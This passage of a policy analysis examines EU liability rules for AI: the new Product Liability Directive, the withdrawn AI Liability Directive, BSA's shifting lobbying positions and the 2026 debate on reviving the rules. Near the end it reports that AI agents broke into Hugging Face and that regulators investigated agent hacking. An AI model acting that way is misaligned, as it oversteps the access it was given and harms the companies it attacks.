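BSA was right that plausibility is a low threshold, but the EU probably could not have raised it much. The patient asks for the dosing logs because she cannot yet prove that the app was defective. If she needed strong evidence of a defect to get them, disclosure would help only the people who needed it least. The limits on what she can obtain protect a developer more than a higher threshold would.

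On trade secrets, BSA wanted courts to consider whether confidential information was "relevant and necessary" to show that the product was defective. The draft already covered most of this by limiting disclosure to relevant evidence and to what was necessary and proportionate, and by requiring courts to weigh the protection of trade secrets. Proportionality can protect a developer more than BSA's wording, since a court may find a document useful to the claimant and still restrict its disclosure because of the harm to the developer. The draft also let courts redact documents and limit who could read them or attend hearings. In the insulin case, a court might let the patient's expert inspect the dosing model without letting anyone else see it.

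BSA also wanted requests limited to information about the defect, the causal link and the identity of the liable company. Recital 42 of the European Union's final text comes close to this, stating that courts should avoid "non-specific searches" for irrelevant information. But BSA had also hoped to prevent national courts from interpreting the rules differently. Recital 43 makes that difficult because it leaves to national law how specific a request must be and what penalties, beyond the presumption of a defect, apply for refusing to disclose. A court in one member state could accept a request for "all safety testing" that a court in another would reject as too vague.

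The most useful change for developers is the claimant's duty to disclose evidence, which BSA's paper did not request. The duty was absent from the draft but appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which sets out the compromise that negotiators reached on 14 December 2023. Customers often configure enterprise software themselves and hold the records of how they used it. However, the duty applies only to the claimant. If a customer such as a clinic holds the records and is not a party to the case, the developer has to rely on national law or on its contract with the clinic.

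In its complaint about complexity, BSA overlooked recital 34 of the draft, which listed four factors for courts to consider: the product, the technology, the information the claimant would have to analyse, and the causal link. The recital's examples include innovative medical devices and machine learning, so the insulin app would clearly be a candidate. But BSA had asked for a threshold, which a list of factors does not provide. A developer of ordinary payroll or database software still cannot be sure whether a court would find its product complex enough.

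BSA also argued that complexity was not a problem at all, since liability depends on whether a product is defective, not on why. This is partly true, because the patient does not have to find the faulty line of code. But she does have to show that the overdose came from the app and not from a bad sensor reading or her own mistake. With an opaque model, that may be impossible without knowing how it reached its answer.

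All of these objections concerned the draft PLD. The AILD had the same plausibility threshold and the same limit on disclosure, and it also let people seek evidence before they sued. BSA did not criticise those rules in its March 2023 paper, where it asked the EU to leave AI to the AILD. It had questioned shifting the burden of proof for AI in its January 2022 paper, but that was before the AILD existed. BSA probably treated the two directives differently because of what a claimant had to prove overall. Under the AILD, a developer would have faced disclosure only for high-risk systems, and liability only if it was at fault.

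### Whether the rules still ask too much of victims

Legal scholars have criticised the proposals from the opposite direction. Li and Schütte, in *The Proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* (2024), pointed out that the AILD did not define a "plausible" claim, so the Court of Justice would have had to settle its meaning. They also saw a paradox in that victims could obtain evidence only if an AI system had caused their damage, but might need that evidence to find out whether one had.

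The paradox is real but narrower than Li and Schütte suggest. They wrote that a potential claimant would have to prove that an AI system caused the damage, whereas Article 3 required only a plausible claim about a system "suspected of having caused damage". The insulin patient could meet that test with her pump's history. Someone who applied for a job through an employer's software and never heard back might have no evidence to present. The new PLD has the same plausibility test, but the problem should arise less often under it because claimants usually know which product injured them.

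Li and Schütte also argued that the AILD gave companies outside the lawsuit no incentive to disclose, since only a defendant faced the presumption of breach. They overlook the penalties that national courts can already impose on anyone who disobeys an order. Their point about national law is stronger. In some member states, a claimant who proves fault must show that the defendant was personally to blame as well as in breach of a duty. In those states, the patient could have lost her case against the clinic even with the benefit of every presumption in the AILD.

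Under the new PLD's test of excessive difficulty, victims do not have to explain how the model works, but they do have to show that a defect is likely. They may need to pay an expert to help show this long before they receive any compensation, and if the injury is minor, the expert may cost more than the claim is worth.

*The European AI Liability Directives* (Hacker, 2023) called the two proposals "half-hearted" because they relied on disclosure and narrowly defined presumptions. It proposed "truly strict" liability for high-risk systems that society does not expect to cause harm, including medical AI and autonomous vehicles. For systems that inevitably disadvantage some people, such as credit scoring, it preferred rebuttable presumptions of a defect and a causal link. BSA's fallback request of January 2022 was partly similar, in that it would have limited liability without fault or defect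 to the highest-risk AI. However, people harmed by other AI would have had to prove their claims under the existing rules.

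## From support for the AI Liability Directive to the call for its withdrawal

Less than two years after asking the EU to leave AI to the AILD, BSA asked it to abandon that directive. By then the EU had adopted the new PLD, which covers AI systems, and BSA cited this as a reason to drop the AILD.

### BSA's positions from 2022 to 2025

In January 2022, before the AILD existed, BSA opposed AI-specific liability rules. It argued that AI was too broad a category for a single regime, since the same rules would apply to a driverless car and a program that predicts which paint colour a shopper might like. It also warned that suppliers afraid of extra liability might withhold AI products that would make people safer. It wanted any reform to be technology-neutral until someone had shown a need for AI-specific duties.

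The Commission proposed an AI-specific law eight months later. BSA (2022) responded the same day, welcoming the effort to harmonise AI rules and particularly the aim of aligning the AILD with the AI Act. It asked legislators to base liability on risk and to assign it to whichever company was best placed to prevent harm. BSA did not comment on the presumptions or on disclosure, so it supported the directive's general design but not necessarily its main tools. Europe's chambers of commerce were similarly cautious. Eurochambres' *European Commission’s proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive (AILD)* (2023) welcomed a degree of harmonisation but raised concerns about the effects on national court procedure.

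BSA's support for the AILD was strongest in March 2023, when it wrote that the directive "would best serve to address the specific concerns brought about by AI" and asked the EU to take AI systems out of the draft PLD altogether. Its reasons were that the AILD was directly linked to the AI Act, that it provided for a review after five years, and that a case falling under both directives would leave developers unsure of their position.

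On 29 January 2025, BSA and 11 other associations asked the EU to withdraw the AILD. The others included lobby groups for American technology companies and for makers of medicines, medical devices and household appliances. In MedTech Europe's *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025), they called the directive's added value "at best, unclear". They argued that the new PLD already covered AI and that the EU should test it in practice before adding anything.

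### A constant aim or a reversal

BSA may have wanted a single liability regime for AI, as light as possible, throughout. While the PLD was under negotiation, the AILD was the lighter of the two because it kept the requirement of fault. Once the EU had included AI in the PLD, the AILD would have added to strict liability instead of replacing it. BSA had already objected to overlapping regimes in 2023. Dropping the AILD also brought the EU closer to what BSA had wanted in January 2022, since the new PLD applies to all products and the AILD would have applied only to AI.

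BSA's position also looks like a reversal. In 2023 it used the AILD as a reason to keep AI out of the PLD, and in 2025 it used the PLD as a reason to withdraw the AILD. If the EU had granted both requests, neither directive would have covered AI, although BSA never made the two requests at the same time. The idea of a single regime also has a weakness, because the directives covered different harms. BSA had called the AILD the best way to address AI's particular problems. Those problems included discrimination and other harms that the PLD did not cover, so adopting the PLD did not solve them.

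BSA has apparently never explained why it changed its position. Its press release announcing the joint request (BSA, 2025) repeated the coalition's arguments and did not mention its earlier support. As far as the public record shows, the AILD had not become less favourable to software developers in the meantime. According to Sasdelli's article for the law firm Bird & Bird, *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, the Commission revised the text in July 2024 and gave more responsibility to companies that deploy AI. BSA had been asking for that since 2022.

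A constant aim explains the timing better, since the main change had been the adoption of the PLD. But it explains BSA's interests, not its arguments. A trade association can reasonably prefer one law to two, but it should then say why the law it had recommended for AI was no longer needed for the harms that only that law addressed.

### Whether there was a gap

The coalition's most important premise was that nobody had shown a gap in the law. BSA's own example of a bank that uses AI to score consumer loans is a good test of that premise. Suppose flawed training data makes the tool score self-employed women too low, and the bank approves or rejects loans on the score alone. A woman the bank turns down has to borrow elsewhere and pays EUR 8,000 more in interest.

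Under Article 6 of the new PLD, she has no claim against the developer or the bank because she has suffered no injury, property damage or loss of data. Recital 24 of the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2024) confirms that discrimination, privacy infringements and "pure economic loss" do not by themselves lead to liability. Pure economic loss is financial loss, such as her interest payments, that does not result from injury or property damage.

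Recital 24 leaves her free to claim under other laws, and the AILD would have made such a claim easier to prove. The AI Act treats tools that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so she could have asked a court to order the developer to disclose its records on training data. If those records showed a breach of the AI Act, the court might have presumed that the breach led to her low score.

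The AILD would have helped her less if a loan officer had made the final decision, because it excluded systems that only advise. *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), an analysis on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, suggests a way around this exclusion. In the *Schufa* case, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a court might have found that the tool, rather than the officer who followed it, caused the harm.

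EU law therefore had a gap, but this does not prove that people were losing good claims because of it. Peter Craddock, a lawyer quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that victims of AI discrimination can still sue under national law, and thought that the differences between countries usually had little effect on the outcome. But national law does not always give victims the evidence they need. *Anatomy of a Fall* cites a 2014 judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected a credit scoring formula as a trade secret. The paper also notes a common criticism that the AILD lacked a firm empirical basis, much the same complaint BSA had made about the consultation in 2022.

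The coalition's own evidence was weaker than this criticism. It cited an appraisal by the European Parliamentary Research Service as confirming "the absence of evidence of a clear legal gap". But as the coalition described it, the appraisal found that the Commission had not clearly explained how the AILD would interact with laws such as the PLD. That lack of clarity does not show that victims already had adequate remedies.

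The same research service had published a longer study in September 2024, which the coalition did not mention. Its author, Philipp Hacker, had called the two proposals "half-hearted" the year before. The study recommended extending the AILD to general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software, and eventually replacing it with a software liability regulation, which would apply directly in every member state and so prevent national versions from diverging. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*, a July 2025 study for the Parliament found both the new PLD and the AILD inadequate for high-risk AI. Both studies contradict the coalition on the gap, though neither supports the AILD as the Commission had drafted it.

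### Overlap, contracts and competitiveness

The coalition listed other laws that apply to AI, including the AI Act, the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. Most of these laws impose duties on companies but do not compensate people harmed by a breach. The AILD would have made claims over such breaches easier to prove without adding to those duties, according to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence (AI Liability Directive)* (2022).

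The GDPR overlaps with the AILD in the loan example, since it entitles people to compensation for unlawful data processing. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided a month after the coalition's statement, the Court of Justice held that someone subject to an automated credit assessment can demand an explanation of how the company used their data. This right would give the rejected borrower some of the information she needs, but not a presumption that the tool's flaws caused her loss. The GDPR also does not help a company that suffers harm.

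The case for waiting to see how courts applied the new PLD was stronger. The two directives had similar rules on disclosure and presumptions, so early PLD cases could show whether claimants misuse disclosure or whether judges in different countries interpret "plausible" differently. But those cases will all concern injury or damage to property or data, so they cannot show how hard it is to prove discrimination by a scoring tool.

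The coalition's least convincing argument was that the AILD risked disrupting how companies divide liability by contract along a supply chain. The directive applied only to non-contractual claims, so if the bank had to compensate the borrower, its contract with the developer would still have determined how much it could recover. The AILD could have had an indirect effect by exposing the developer to more claims directly from borrowers, which a cap in its contract with the bank could not limit. But national law already allowed such claims, and the AILD would only have made them easier to win.

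The European Commission, by contrast, had expected the AILD to help competitiveness. It estimated that the directive would add between EUR 500 million and EUR 1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025, and raise the production value of the relevant cross-border trade by 5 to 7%. It expected companies to gain because national laws would differ less, making legal advice cheaper and risks easier to insure. *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, made a similar case after the withdrawal, describing the alternative as "legal roulette".

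The Commission's figures look optimistic. They compare the AILD with a future in which member states each pass their own AI liability rules, which few had started to do. The directive also left so much to national law that, as Verfassungsblog points out, a company selling across borders would still have needed lawyers in each country. Verfassungsblog concludes that the AILD would have helped victims more than businesses. The coalition, however, offered no estimate and relied on a 2024 report on EU competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, which called for simpler rules in general.

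### How the Commission withdrew the proposal

The AILD was in difficulty long before BSA turned against it. The Parliament and the Council put off substantial work on it until they had adopted the AI Act, and member states' diplomats expressed indifference to it, according to Sasdelli. The law firm Linklaters reported in *EU AI Liability Directive on hold* that, by mid-2024, both institutions were questioning whether the project still made sense. The European Commission nevertheless sent them its revised text that July.

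Work on the AILD continued in January 2025. Agence Europe's *Timetable for AI liability directive coming into focus* reported that Axel Voss, the German centre-right MEP in charge of the proposal, planned to publish a draft report on 4 June, with votes in early 2026. Poland, which chaired the Council at the time, had made the directive one of its priorities. Stieffatre reported in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* that Voss defended the proposal as a way to combine 27 national laws but said Parliament would consider dropping it if it added no value. The coalition published its statement the day before Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee held a hearing on the directive.

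On 11 February, 13 days after that statement, the Commission adopted its work programme for 2025 and listed the AILD among the proposals it intended to withdraw. According to IAPP, the Commission's stated reason was "no foreseeable agreement". The Commission added that it would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. On the same day, US Vice President JD Vance criticised European technology regulation at an AI summit in Paris.

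Parliament was divided over the decision. Its Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee issued an opinion calling the directive premature and unnecessary, and asked the Legal Affairs Committee to propose rejecting it. Sasdelli dates the opinion to 24 February, but Parliament's timeline dates it to May, so the earlier version was probably a draft. Voss's own group, the centre-right EPP, also opposed the directive, but he and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, asked the Commission to revive an updated version, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*.

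The Commission published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025. Parliament could have challenged it in the Court of Justice, but its Legal Affairs Committee rejected that idea on 3 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. The law firm Baker McKenzie wrote in January 2026 that fault-based claims over AI are again a matter for national law.

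### What is known about industry's influence

Voss blamed lobbying for the withdrawal. He told IAPP that the Commission had "caved" to technology companies that were terrified of being held accountable. But Ioana Mazilescu, a Commission official, told the Internal Market Committee on 18 February that the main reason was the difficulty of the proposal.

Member states had been indifferent to the directive since well before January 2025, which supports the Commission's prediction of deadlock. But the Commission made that prediction before Parliament had produced a draft report and while the Council's chair still wanted to continue. Its wider campaign to simplify EU law probably made it more willing to give up on the directive. In their statement, the associations welcomed that campaign and presented the withdrawal as a way to advance it, so they may have been asking for something the Commission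 already wanted to do.

There seems to be no public evidence that the joint statement changed the Commission's mind, and its publication 13 days before the Commission's decision does not prove that it did. The same is true of Vance's speech. Verfassungsblog accepts that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but notes that the directive's prospects were already poor. It is also unclear how much industry had contributed to the governments' lack of interest over the preceding two years, which may have mattered more than the statement.

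### The attempt to revive AI liability rules in 2026

The question returned in 2026 because of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face that summer, and that the Commission began investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking by agents. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, said in the podcast interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that such incidents had convinced several MEPs that European businesses and citizens lacked protection when AI companies' experiments went wrong.

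The new PLD would not help a company in Hugging Face's position, because only natural persons can claim for their losses under it. It also applies only to products that have been placed on the market or put into service, which may rule out a model still in testing. The AILD would have covered claims by companies and would not have required a defective product, so it might have made a fault claim easier.

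MEPs debated the withdrawal in plenary on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called it "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new liability act that would also cover testing and development. She compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay. The comparison works for physical injury, which the new PLD already covers, but not for a rejected borrower or a hacked company.

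Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook and that the Socialists and Greens were living on another planet. Parts of the Act were not yet in force, and Kokalari had led Parliament's work on amendments that delayed a central part of it. Even once fully in force, the Act would let regulators fine a company but would not compensate anybody, as Benifei had pointed out to Jahangir. The centre-right was also divided, with Voss calling for an international inspection system for AI that would include liability requirements, according to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*.

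Commissioner Jozef Síkela told MEPs that the Commission had supported the AILD but had met "a big reluctance by the Council". He also said the AI Act and the new PLD already covered some aspects of liability. Soares reports no promise of a new proposal. A majority in Parliament could not have forced one through, since the Commission decides whether to propose EU laws and the member states would have to agree.

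BSA does not appear to have taken a public position on the revival, and its 2026 statements on EU digital policy concern other matters. The published summary of BSA's *Response to the European Commission Public Consultation on the Digital Fitness Check* (2026) calls for less duplication between laws and a more targeted approach to AI, without mentioning liability. In July, BSA (2026) urged the Commission to interpret the AI Act's high-risk category in line with the Act's risk-based approach. If the EU revived the AILD in its old form, that category would again determine which systems were subject to disclosure.
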